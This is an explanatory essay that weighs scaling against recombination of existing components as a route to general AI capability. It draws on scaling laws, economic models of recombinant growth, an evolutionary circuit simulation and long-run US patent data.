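# Could general AI capability come from recombining existing components rather than from scaling?

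## The question and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great quantity of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, translate, answer questions and produce working code. These models have improved very quickly since about 2020, and most of the improvement is attributed to scaling and recombination. Scaling means giving a largely unchanged design more compute, data or parameters. Recombination means making something new by joining, rearranging or removing existing components. Anyone forecasting the next few years has to decide which contributes more. If it is scaling, they can rely on budgets, chip output and electricity supply. If it is recombination, a large gain could come from an arrangement nobody has tried yet, running on existing hardware, and forecasters would see little sign of it in spending figures.

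### How developers build and use a language model

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion. The network's design determines which units send their output to which others. Most leading models use the transformer, a design introduced in 2017, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The transformer relies on attention, a mechanism that identifies which parts of the input matter most for interpreting the rest.

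Pretraining is the first and broadest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers feed the model a collection of text that can run to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual score is the loss, which is the average over all positions of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also expresses the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of ten corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

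Pretraining produces a base model, which is the model before any further training or added tools. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train it further. Fine-tuning on worked examples teaches it to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes it towards outputs that people prefer. In mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, so developers can reward the model for being correct without using human judges.

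A scaffold, or harness, is software around a finished model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an AI agent as a model plus a harness. The harness writes the prompt, reads the reply, runs any tool the model calls (such as a web search or a piece of code), adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process until the task is complete. The same distinction applies to GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

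Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for transformers. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token:

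C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text would need about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the finished model costs only the two-operation part, but that cost recurs with every token, and a model that reasons at length before answering writes a great many. Compute can therefore grow in two places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, found that recent gains had come increasingly from further training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

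### Components, recombination and scaling

A component is a method, model, tool or dataset that already works on its own and can serve as a part of something larger. This definition is hard to apply because components often contain other components. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, give the example of GPS, which consists of atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. An atomic clock in turn consists of lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers, and GPS itself goes into guided missiles and earthquake monitors. GPS has three components or at least 13, depending on how finely it is divided. They concede that there is in general no objective criterion for when a recurring group of parts should count as a unit. They propose counting a group as one if treating it as a single piece makes new technologies easier to reach. AI components nest in the same way.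 Attention is a component of the transformer, which is a component of ChatGPT, which is a component of any product that runs on it.

Recombination can change how the parts of a product fit together without changing the parts. Henderson and Clark (1990) described innovations of this kind in *Architectural Innovation*, a study of makers of chip-printing equipment. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) uses a looser definition, in which an invention brings together technologies, "either new or already in use", in a way not seen before. Under this definition, a device with a wholly original part still counts as a combination. Under the narrower one, the original part cannot be attributed to recombination.

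Even careful readers disagree about which cases count as recombination. In *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025), annotators with scientific doctorates and detailed guidelines marked which AI abstracts described a recombination. Their agreement on whether an abstract described one was 0.578 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The resulting catalogue of about 28,000 cases from papers of 2019 to 2024 also includes "inspirations", such as coordinating drones the way birds flock, although a flock of birds is not a component in the sense above.

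Scaling looks easier to define because it can be measured, and Kaplan and colleagues measure it in parameters, data and compute. Their results also help clarify what "largely unchanged design" means. At a similar parameter count, the network's proportions had little effect on its loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Making a transformer deeper or wider therefore counts as scaling.

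Training the same design on ten times as much text of the same kind is pure scaling. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to dataset size to the power −0.095 when data is the only limit, so ten times as much data lowers it by about a fifth. The gain is smaller if the model is too small for the extra text. The case is less clear when the new text differs in kind because it was filtered better or generated by another model. A dataset is a component, so exchanging one for another is recombination, even if the token count also rises.

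Chinchilla, the model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fits neither category well. It had a quarter as many parameters as the earlier model Gopher (70 billion against 280 billion) and was trained on four times as much data. In the formula above, the two changes cancel, so compute stays the same, but Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Its developers had found a better ratio of data to parameters, both of which labs were already increasing. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts this as a software innovation, but it could equally be counted as scaling done properly.

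Removing a component can also be recombination. Fink and Teimouri treat a technology as a set of distinct components, so a new design that drops one and still works counts as a new combination. Researchers also remove parts in ablations, but they do so to measure what each part contributes, and they may have no use for the reduced system afterwards. Fink and Teimouri count repeats of a component once, so removing one of 48 similar layers leaves the set unchanged and only scales the model down.

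The rule about repeats also helps classify a thousand copies of one model working together. The copies add no new component, and they multiply the compute in use by about a thousand without changing the training compute. But copies that never communicate only produce a thousand answers to choose from. To work as a team, they need something that splits up the job, passes messages and merges the results, and that is an additional component. Going from one copy to a working team is therefore recombination, while going from a team of ten to a team of a thousand is mostly scaling.

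### What counts as general

General capability here means the ability of one system, or of several working together, to do most of the cognitive tasks that people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) requires the ability to do any task that humans can routinely perform. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, which it divides into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on which a level 4 agent can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains and a level 5 agent across all of them. The definition used here corresponds to about level 4 on that scale.

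All these definitions rely on a comparison with people, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that this comparison has no fixed reference point. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or budget of resources.

Tools are the most contentious part of the question about recombination. A model with web search can answer factual questions it would otherwise get wrong, and a model that takes in very long texts can work on a codebase it has never stored. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". In their view, these mask a missing ability to learn from experience, and long-text input fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who cares only about what a system gets done could reply that people use notebooks too. The disagreement directly affects a system's score, because the same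 scaffold can be counted as part of the capability or as hiding its absence. Averaging adds to the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 percent overall with zero for long-term memory.

### Three claims in one question

The question as people usually put it runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One, the invention claim, is that new model designs and training methods come from recombining old ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) starts from this premise for technology in general, and adds that combinations of distant ideas are riskier than combinations of near ones but more radical and profitable when they succeed. Patents, citations and the ancestry of particular designs are relevant to the invention claim. It could be completely true even if each new design needed a bigger computer than the last.

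Another version of the claim is that a finished model becomes general once it has tools and memory. Its parameters don't change, and the natural test is to compare the same model with and without those tools and memory.

The remaining claim is that agents that are each limited can be general as a group, which Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI. A fair test compares the group with its best single member and gives both the same total compute, since a group that wins by using more compute may have won because of scaling. Good evidence that tools add capability does not show that groups do, because an agent with an excellent memory and a full set of tools might have little need for other agents.

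### Contributing and sufficing

Recombination contributes if some new arrangement of components does better with the same compute, or equally well with less. Hardly anyone denies that this happens. Epoch AI defines progress in AI software in these terms, as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Even a firm believer in scaling can welcome every such fall, because it lets the next purchase of chips achieve more. Only the much stronger claim that recombination suffices at fixed compute competes with scaling. Under that claim, new arrangements alone would bring systems to general capability even if compute were frozen at some level.

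The question must also specify which compute is held fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training, experiments and running AI researchers as separate demands on compute, any of which could become the bottleneck. A laboratory that doubles its experiments while keeping its training runs the same size has not held its compute fixed. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a similar accounting problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the best models because it needs a teacher that already exists.

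The Epoch AI essay does not rule out innovations that greatly increase capability without more training compute. Its author suspects that they are hard to find, because otherwise someone would already have found them. This argument is reasonable for components that have been available for a decade, but weaker for combinations whose components appeared last year.

### Four ways the two could relate

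Recombination and scaling are substitutes if either can replace the other. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with the same training compute. Better software produced a gain that might otherwise have come from a larger training run.

If recombination and scaling are complements, more of one is worth little without more of the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. In the standard formula, holding one input fixed limits output when σ is below one, no matter how much the other grows, but not when σ is above one. A low σ would therefore make it very hard to defend the claim that recombination is sufficient at fixed compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence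 Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for a related pair of inputs, research compute and research labour. In its baseline model they are strong substitutes, but accounting for the growing size of frontier experiments changes the estimate to about zero. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on compute as a bottleneck as mixed.

The order of recombination and scaling may also matter. Recombination can come first, when a new design has a modest advantage in small models that grows with scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer's lead over the LSTM, the previous leading design for language modelling, widened as compute grew. In other cases, a recombination is worth trying only after models have been scaled up. Epoch AI suggests in the same essay that RLHF and training in step-by-step reasoning would have been a waste of time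 on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important at the sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scaffolds may also depend on earlier scaling, because many of them rely on a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which van Duijn and colleagues associate with very large models.

Testing an old and a new design, each at low and high compute, would show whether design and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, the new design at low compute would match the old one at high compute. If they are complements, the large gain would appear only when the new design is run at high compute. That result would be the same whether the new design or the high compute came first, so determining the order requires historical evidence.

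### What each side holds

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the case for scaling to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in February 2026. Clever new techniques matter little, on this view, and a few ingredients matter a great deal: compute, plenty of good and varied data, long training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and numerical stability. More of these brings more general ability, in reinforcement learning as it did in pretraining. (Data quality and the choice of objective could both pass for design, so the sides are closer than their slogans.)

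The case for recombination is that most of the parts needed for general capability already exist, but the right arrangement of them is missing. A new arrangement could then bring a large gain in capability without a matching rise in compute. Tomašev and colleagues allow that this could happen suddenly, if a better way of dividing tasks turned a network of existing agents into a general system.

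## How a fixed stock of parts can keep producing new things

The case for recombination assumes that existing parts still have valuable arrangements that nobody has tried. Counting the possible combinations makes this plausible. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A twenty-first adds 20 pairs (one with each old component) and 190 triples (one with each old pair). If combinations can be any size, 20 components have 2²⁰ of them, or about 1.05 million, because each component is either in or out. Each further component doubles the total, so 40 components have about 1.1 trillion. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on economic models of invention, calculates that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as the observable universe has atoms.

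Most of these combinations are presumably worthless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) recounts that the economist George Akerlof reportedly responded to such numbers at a seminar by asking whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. The theory of recombinant growth concerns how fast people find the good combinations and what stops them.

### When ideas outnumber the means to test them

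Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, likened invention to an agricultural research station cross-pollinating existing plants to get better varieties. In this model, researchers pair two existing ideas and try to develop the pair. If it works, it joins the stock of ideas and can be paired again. Weitzman's example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as a light-bulb filament, with the rest of the apparatus, before one worked. Later inventors could use the finished bulb as a part of desk lamps and headlights.

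*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example with 100 ideas, in which 1 percent of pairs produce a new idea. The 4,950 possible pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas have 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for about five rounds and then explodes. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model, with random tinkering in place of deliberate research, to explain the Industrial Revolution. On their account, the same process had run for at least 200,000 years and was certain to produce a sudden takeoff after a very long slow period. Their model does not explain why the takeoff came in Britain. Endless explosive growth also fits the past century poorly, because income per person in the United States grew at a fairly constant rate.

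Weitzman answers that testing takes resources. Suppose it costs $1 million to find out whether a pair works. The entire US output of 2020 would then pay for 21 million tests, more than enough for the 1.6 million untested pairs in the fifth round of the example, but only enough for about one in seven of the 153 million in the sixth. From then on, a larger stock of ideas makes no difference, because researchers already have more pairs than they can ever test. Progress then depends on the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. In AI, where testing a combination often means training a model, much of that capacity is compute.

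Long-run growth depends on the share of pairs that work. If that share stays constant, growth is steady. If ideas become harder to combine as they get more complicated, growth can stop, and if they become easier to combine, it can accelerate without limit. Weitzman's model allows all three outcomes, so on its own it is little help in forecasting.

### Only the best combination counts

Weitzman's pairs either work or fail, but Jones gives each combination a value drawn at random from a fixed distribution. He assumes that people use only the best combination they have found. This seems closer to how technology develops. People valued the light bulb mainly because it was better than a candle, rather than because it gave them a second way to make light.

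Jones shows that after K independent draws, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. After a million draws, the next one has about a one-in-a-million chance of setting a record. The distribution determines how large the record will be.

Take an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, in which the chance that a value exceeds x is e⁻ˣ. The best of K draws should lie roughly where only one draw in K would exceed it, which is at x = ln K. The exact average is slightly higher:

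expected best of K draws ≈ ln K + 0.58

Testing every combination of 20 parts gives K = 2²⁰ and an expected best of 13.86 + 0.58, or about 14.4. With 40 parts, the expected best is about 28.3. Each extra part adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the expected best but doubles the number of tests.

If researchers have 40 parts but can run only a million tests, and they choose the combinations at random, the expected best falls back to 14.4. They have tested less than a millionth of the possible combinations. The 20 extra parts don't help because a random million combinations from the larger collection are no better than a random million from the smaller one.

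Other distributions give very different values. High values are rarer in a normal distribution (here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) than in the exponential one. They are much more common in a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is x to the power −β, which falls slowly as x grows. The figures below are expected values of the best combination. Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

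| Distribution of values | 20 parts, all combinations tested | 40 parts, all combinations tested | 40 parts, a million random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.9 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | 14.4 | 28.3 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, β = 2 | about 1,800 | about 1.9 million | about 1,800 |

A heavy tail makes random testing far more rewarding. In the exponential case, doubling the number of tests adds 0.69 to the expected best value, and in the Pareto case it raises that value by 41 percent, however high it already is. But a heavy tail does not make the additional parts useful. With a million random tests, 40 parts do no better than 20 in any row of the table.

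The tail also affects how far progress is concentrated in a few large advances instead of many small ones. In the exponential case, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, so when the best value is 14.4, that is an improvement of about 7 percent. In the Pareto case with β = 2, a new record is on average twice as good as the old one. Someone who expects a single new arrangement to transform AI is implicitly assuming a heavy tail. Jones thinks the thin-tailed version fits the economy better, partly because the number of patents has risen so much without a matching rise in growth.

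Jones wanted to explain steady economic growth. Samuel Kortum's earlier model produced it only with a Pareto distribution. Jones found that a thin tail is enough if the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year and researchers evaluate every recipe. Better recipes become rarer very quickly, but the number of recipes grows just as fast, so the two effects cancel. But growth accelerates if the tail is somewhat heavier, as in the lognormal distribution, and the best recipe's value rises by only a constant amount each year if the tail is much thinner, as in the Gompertz distribution. Probably no one can know in advance which of these tails describes combinations of AI methods.

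### Stepping stones

In Jones's basic calculation, a combination of 30 parts is as easy to try as a pair. But engineers usually build complex devices in steps. For example, they build an amplifier, use it to build an oscillator, and use both to build a radio transmitter. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested how much these intermediate steps matter.

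Their program starts with a single component, the NAND gate, an elementary circuit whose output is false only when both inputs are true. At each step the program picks between 2 and 12 components, wires them together at random and compares the result with a list of needs, which are useful logical functions such as AND, comparing two numbers or adding them. If the new circuit comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or does the same job more efficiently, the program stores it as a component for later steps. The program can therefore build on partial successes. For example, one stored circuit computed the two high-order bits of a sum correctly but the lowest bit wrongly, and the program later made a working adder by wiring a correction onto it.

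Within 250,000 steps, runs of the basic version produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers. When Arthur and Polak limited the list to needs useful for addition, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. More than 10^177,554 functions are possible with that many inputs and outputs, so a search that had to find the adder directly would have had practically no chance of succeeding.

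They then removed one need from the shorter list, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit. Without it, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The starting gate and the wiring procedure were unchanged, so the program could still build a full adder, but it would no longer keep one for meeting that need. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur compares this to radar, which might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. On this view, an arrangement may be out of reach even when all of its elementary parts are available, because nobody has yet had a use for an intermediate one.

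It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves, and large adders consist of smaller adders in a repeating pattern. When they used random functions as targets, the program often failed to reach them, and random functions also made worse stepping stones. The choice of parts was also partly guided, since about half of the program's picks came from a small pool containing the original gate and the circuits that already met a need exactly. The experiment therefore supports recombination for problems that break down into useful sub-problems. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether general capability is such a problem.

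Arthur describes long stretches of the simulation in which little happened, until a key circuit appeared and several others quickly followed. For example, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders soon afterwards. During a quiet stretch, a forecaster would have had little warning that new circuits were about to appear.

Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, obtained the original program from Polak and varied the number of searchers. The searchers worked separately but shared every circuit worth keeping. In 20 runs of 100,000 trials each, a single searcher never met all 16 needs. Eight searchers met them all in every run, after 37,000 to 77,000 trials. But eight searchers also build eight circuits per trial, and they produced new inventions less than eight times as fast as a single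 searcher. Suyama and Sato also saw repeated bursts and plateaus, although they caution that they noticed this only after the fact.

### Turning a combination into a part

Storing a finished circuit as a single component saves work whenever a later design needs that circuit, but it also adds one more item to choose from. Fink and Teimouri call this step technological recursion and derived a formula for when it is worthwhile.

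Fink and Teimouri's smallest example has four components, the letters a, b, c and d. The technologies are the ten English words that use only those letters, ignoring repeats and order. A player draws letters at random and counts the words they can make. Adding "ad" to the pool as a ready-made piece multiplies the average number of words by 3.2 for a player who draws one piece and by 1.6 for a player who draws two. With three or more draws, it lowers the average, because the player could have collected a and d separately and now has a smaller chance of getting the other letters. Ready-made modules therefore help most when the searcher can handle only a few parts at a time.

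They applied the formula to three collections:

| Collection | Components | Technologies | Combinations of up to five components | Share that help as ready-made parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 26 letters | 38,970 | 128,413 | 3.4% |
| Recipes | 381 ingredients | 56,498 | 65,157,341 | 0.015% |
| Drug therapies | 901 drugs | 1,363 | 3,130 | 44% |

Fink and Teimouri describe the helpful combinations as rare, which is true of letters and ingredients but hardly of drugs. Between 97 and 99 percent of the helpful combinations were complete technologies, such as whole words rather than fragments. Fink and Teimouri take this as evidence that inventors build new technologies out of finished ones. When they repeated the step 20 times, adding the best pair each time, the number of technologies that a random draw could produce rose by a factor of 2 to 28.

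The evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Fink and Teimouri's calculation uses finished lists and ignores the order in which people invented the items, although they call the data historical. It can show that a collection's structure would have rewarded recursion, but not that this happened. Their way of counting also favours complete technologies. For example, once "ad" is a single piece, drawing it counts as making all three words spelt with only a and d, even though those words were already on the list. With drugs, about 1,360 of the 1,381 helpful combinations are complete therapies, and the list has only 1,363 therapies, so almost every therapy counts as a helpful combination.

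### How fixed the stock is

If each part can appear only once in a combination, a fixed stock of parts eventually runs out of new ones to offer. Forty parts have 1.1 trillion combinations, and once researchers have tested them all, the best value in the exponential example is about 28.3. Reusing parts removes this limit. Arthur and Polak's program needed only one kind of gate because it could use any number of copies and treat each success as a new part. Jones's model likewise lets new ideas serve as ingredients, which is why the smartphone could not come before the telephone and the semiconductor.

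Some new parts come from outside the stock. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, holds that building blocks arise by combination and occasionally when a technology captures a newly discovered natural phenomenon. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measured both sources for patented anti-allergy drugs, using standard chemical groups as the components. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs were new combinations of groups used in earlier drugs, and 13 percent introduced a new group, a share that fell over time. In Teng's model, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 percent at first and to zero in the long run. But among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group drew a stronger stock-market response and more citations from later patents.

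### Independent values, blind search and free tests

Jones treats the value of each combination as independent of the others. That can't be quite right, since two combinations that share 19 of 20 parts will usually perform alike. This similarity reduces the number of independent draws. If the 1.1 trillion combinations of 40 parts came in groups of 1,000 with identical values, the expected best value would fall from 28.3 to about 21.4. Jones leaves correlation to later work but expects the growth result to hold if the correlation falls quickly as combinations share fewer parts.

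Similarity also makes intelligent search possible. If the values of combinations were independent, researchers could learn nothing from past trials about which one to try next. *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018) describes how researchers observe which components have worked well together and then try similar combinations. They can run out of promising ideas this way unless someone finds a new kind of connection. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on whole economies showing that existing combinations of technologies and products provide substantial information about which new ones are feasible.

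The exponential example shows how much guidance helps. Suppose researchers can run only a million tests on combinations of their 40 parts, but have a screen that rejects 999 out of every 1,000 candidates without ever rejecting the best. Their million tests now cover a billion combinations, and the expected best rises from 14.4 to 21.3. A perfect screen of all 1.1 trillion combinations would raise it to 28.3 with a single test. No real screen is this reliable, and one that often rejected the best candidate would lose much of the gain.

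Jones's growth result needs something close to the perfect screen, because researchers in the model evaluate every recipe without using extra resources, even as the number of recipes grows explosively. Jones defends this by suggesting that people discard recipes like chicken ice cream almost at once, much as chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining every line of play. That is plausible for familiar ingredients, but less so for training methods that behave differently in large models, where a researcher may have to run the combination to learn whether it is any good. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if every evaluation used real resources, growth in Jones's model would slow down, since the number of recipes to evaluate would rise faster than any budget.

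Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, include the difficulty of search in their model. Each researcher can reach only part of what is known, and a separate parameter sets how well additional combinations turn into discoveries. At the parameter's lowest value, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. A 1 percent increase in combinations then gives a researcher with access to 20 ideas about 0.07 percent more discoveries, and one with access to 40 ideas about half that gain. Better prediction could raise the parameter, and they expect AI to help with this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), they add that the gains from better prediction may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity.

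A growing library of AI methods is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a large gain is near. More parts help when researchers can afford to test many of the new combinations, or can tell fairly reliably which ones are worth testing. Otherwise, a laboratory with 40 components and a fixed budget may do no better than it did with 20.

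## What patent records show

Models of recombinant growth assume that inventors make most new things out of old ones. US patents offer more than two centuries of evidence on whether they do. To be patented, an invention must be novel, useful and non-obvious. A patent office examiner labels whatever makes it novel with codes from a standard list of technologies, which has about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. Each code consists of a broad class and a narrower subclass. In 505/160, for example, 505 stands for superconductor technology and 160 for measuring or testing devices that use it above 30 kelvin.

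In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Hyejin Youn and three colleagues treated these codes as components and each patent's full set of codes as its combination. They studied patents from 1790 to 2010.

### Counting codes and combinations

Youn and colleagues explain the count with five imaginary patents, whose codes are the letters A to E:

| Year | Patent | Codes | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
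| 1 | 1 | A | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | A, B | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | A, B | No |
| 2 | 4 | C, D, E | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | E | Yes |

These five patents use five codes in four distinct combinations. A combination counts as new here if no earlier patent had exactly the same set of codes. This is looser than requiring a new arrangement of existing parts, so patent 4 counts although all three of its codes are new, and patent 5 counts although it has only one code.

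In the real data, 77 percent of patents have two or more codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, a share that has since fallen to about 12 percent. Roughly 60 percent of new patents bring a new combination and 40 percent reuse an old one, a ratio that has barely changed in almost 200 years. *The language of invention* (2015), the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the study, makes clear that the 60 percent includes new codes as well as new combinations of codes.

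New codes have become rare, however. The number of codes grew as fast as the number of patents until about 1870, and much more slowly after that. By the late nineteenth century, patents had used about 150,000 of the 161,000 codes. So at most about 11,000 later patents can have been the first to use a code, well under 1 percent of the millions that followed.

In a 2011 working paper, Van der Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky sorted patents by four sources of novelty and likewise found "a very limited role" for original technologies. But they also found that the reuse of existing technologies had risen steadily and had recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new patents. That is hard to reconcile with the constant 60 percent, unless the two studies define reuse and recombination differently.

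The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, more than a thousand for every US patent ever granted. Yet inventors reuse old combinations far more often than they would if they picked codes at random, so something evidently guides their search. They also tend to combine closely related technologies. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes come from a single class, compared with about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War. Even in the patent for recombinant DNA, which Youn and colleagues call an undeniable breakthrough, 20 of the 24 codes come from one class.

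### Untried combinations do worse on average but vary more

The study by Youn and colleagues does not cover how good the inventions were. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, used citations from later patents to measure how useful inventions were. Fleming treated subclasses as components and judged a combination's novelty by how familiar it was from earlier patents, according to Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) in *The geography of novel and atypical research*.

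Fleming analysed the citations with negative binomial models, which suit counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. In the usual form, a patent with an expected μ citations has a variance of μ + αμ², where α measures the extra spread. A simple count model estimates only how μ depends on a patent's features. Using a dispersion model, which also estimates how the spread depends on those features, Fleming found that new combinations were both less useful and less predictable.

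A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose that 100 patents with familiar combinations get 5 citations each. Of another 100 with untried combinations, 96 get 2 citations each and 4 get 60 each. The untried group has a lower average, 4.3 against 5, but it contains all the big successes. A company that needs every project to work would do better with familiar combinations, while a field that can discard its failures and keep the best result, as in Jones's growth model, would do better with untried ones.

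Fleming found that, contrary to prediction, reusing individual components had no steady effect on variability, and that heavy reuse eventually increased it. Familiar components can apparently still produce surprises, which mildly supports the expectation of a large gain from a mature stock of methods. Bardhi and Callander (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Recombinant Search*. In their theoretical model, the best way to search at the frontier is to combine a familiar idea from one field with a novel idea from another, advancing at most one field at a time. They report that patents follow this pattern.

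### Finding breakthroughs in the text

Citations are a poor guide to the importance of older inventions because the patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had received ten citations by 2018, the first from 1956. A five-year-old's 2002 patent on a method of swinging on a swing had eleven, including some from patents on DNA-binding proteins. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) gives these examples and proposes a measure that needs only a patent's text, which it applies to more than nine million patents from 1840 to 2010.

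Their method gives a word or phrase more weight if it is frequent in the patent and rare in earlier ones. "Alternating current" therefore weighs heavily in Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888, although tens of thousands of later patents used the phrase. The weighted words give each pair of patents a similarity between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions). The importance of a patent is then a ratio of two sums:

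importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

Kelly and colleagues give a patent a high score if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. They adjust the scores for the year of issue and call the top 10 percent breakthroughs. Tesla's patent is a clear example. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system resembles both earlier and later patents, so it is not a breakthrough on this measure.

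In a test on about 250 historically significant patents, the measure ranked them at the 74th percentile on average, while citations ranked them at the 54th. Most of that gap comes from comparing patents from different periods. After an adjustment for year, the averages are the 78th percentile for the measure and the 75th for citations. The measure also ranks pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

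Breakthroughs per person rose in three waves: 1870 to 1880, 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. These waves look a little like the bursts in Arthur and Polak's simulation, but a surge in research spending, or in patenting within one field such as software, could produce the same pattern. The measured waves may also change with better tools for comparing patents. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) reports that modern language models match human judgements of patent similarity much better than older methods based on word weights.

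In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili (2015) used patents on carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow molecules of carbon) to examine whether breakthroughs were combinations, a question Kelly and colleagues did not address. They identified the patents that started new topics with topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. These patents were more likely to come from a narrow search within one area, contrary to the view that new ideas come from bringing together distant or diverse knowledge. Wide combinations attracted more citations, which Kaplan and Vakili interpret as economic value. Fewer than 1 percent of the patents both started a new topic and were highly cited, but these seemed to have the greatest influence on later inventions.

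This finding is evidence against the view that the most original ideas come from joining distant fields. It is weaker evidence against recombination in general, since Kaplan and Vakili regard narrow search as recombining similar knowledge. The finding also comes from only one area of nanotechnology.

### Examiners make the codes

The code-based results depend on a list of codes that examiners write, chiefly to find earlier inventions and partly to divide up the work. In 1868 the patent office went from 22 classes to 36. The commissioner explained that subjects such as paper and sewing machines had attracted so much attention from inventors that they needed their own divisions. When examiners create a code, they also attach it to the older patents that fit it. A sewing-machine code created in 1868 would therefore appear in today's data to date from the 1840s, because Elias Howe patented a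 sewing machine in 1846.

Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, used archival records to count the patent classes that existed at different times. The number grew fairly steadily, by about two and a half classes a year. When they reconstructed the history from the current list, most classes seemed to date from the nineteenth century, with slower growth afterwards. Reclassification has moved 40 percent of the patents granted in 1976 to a different main class.

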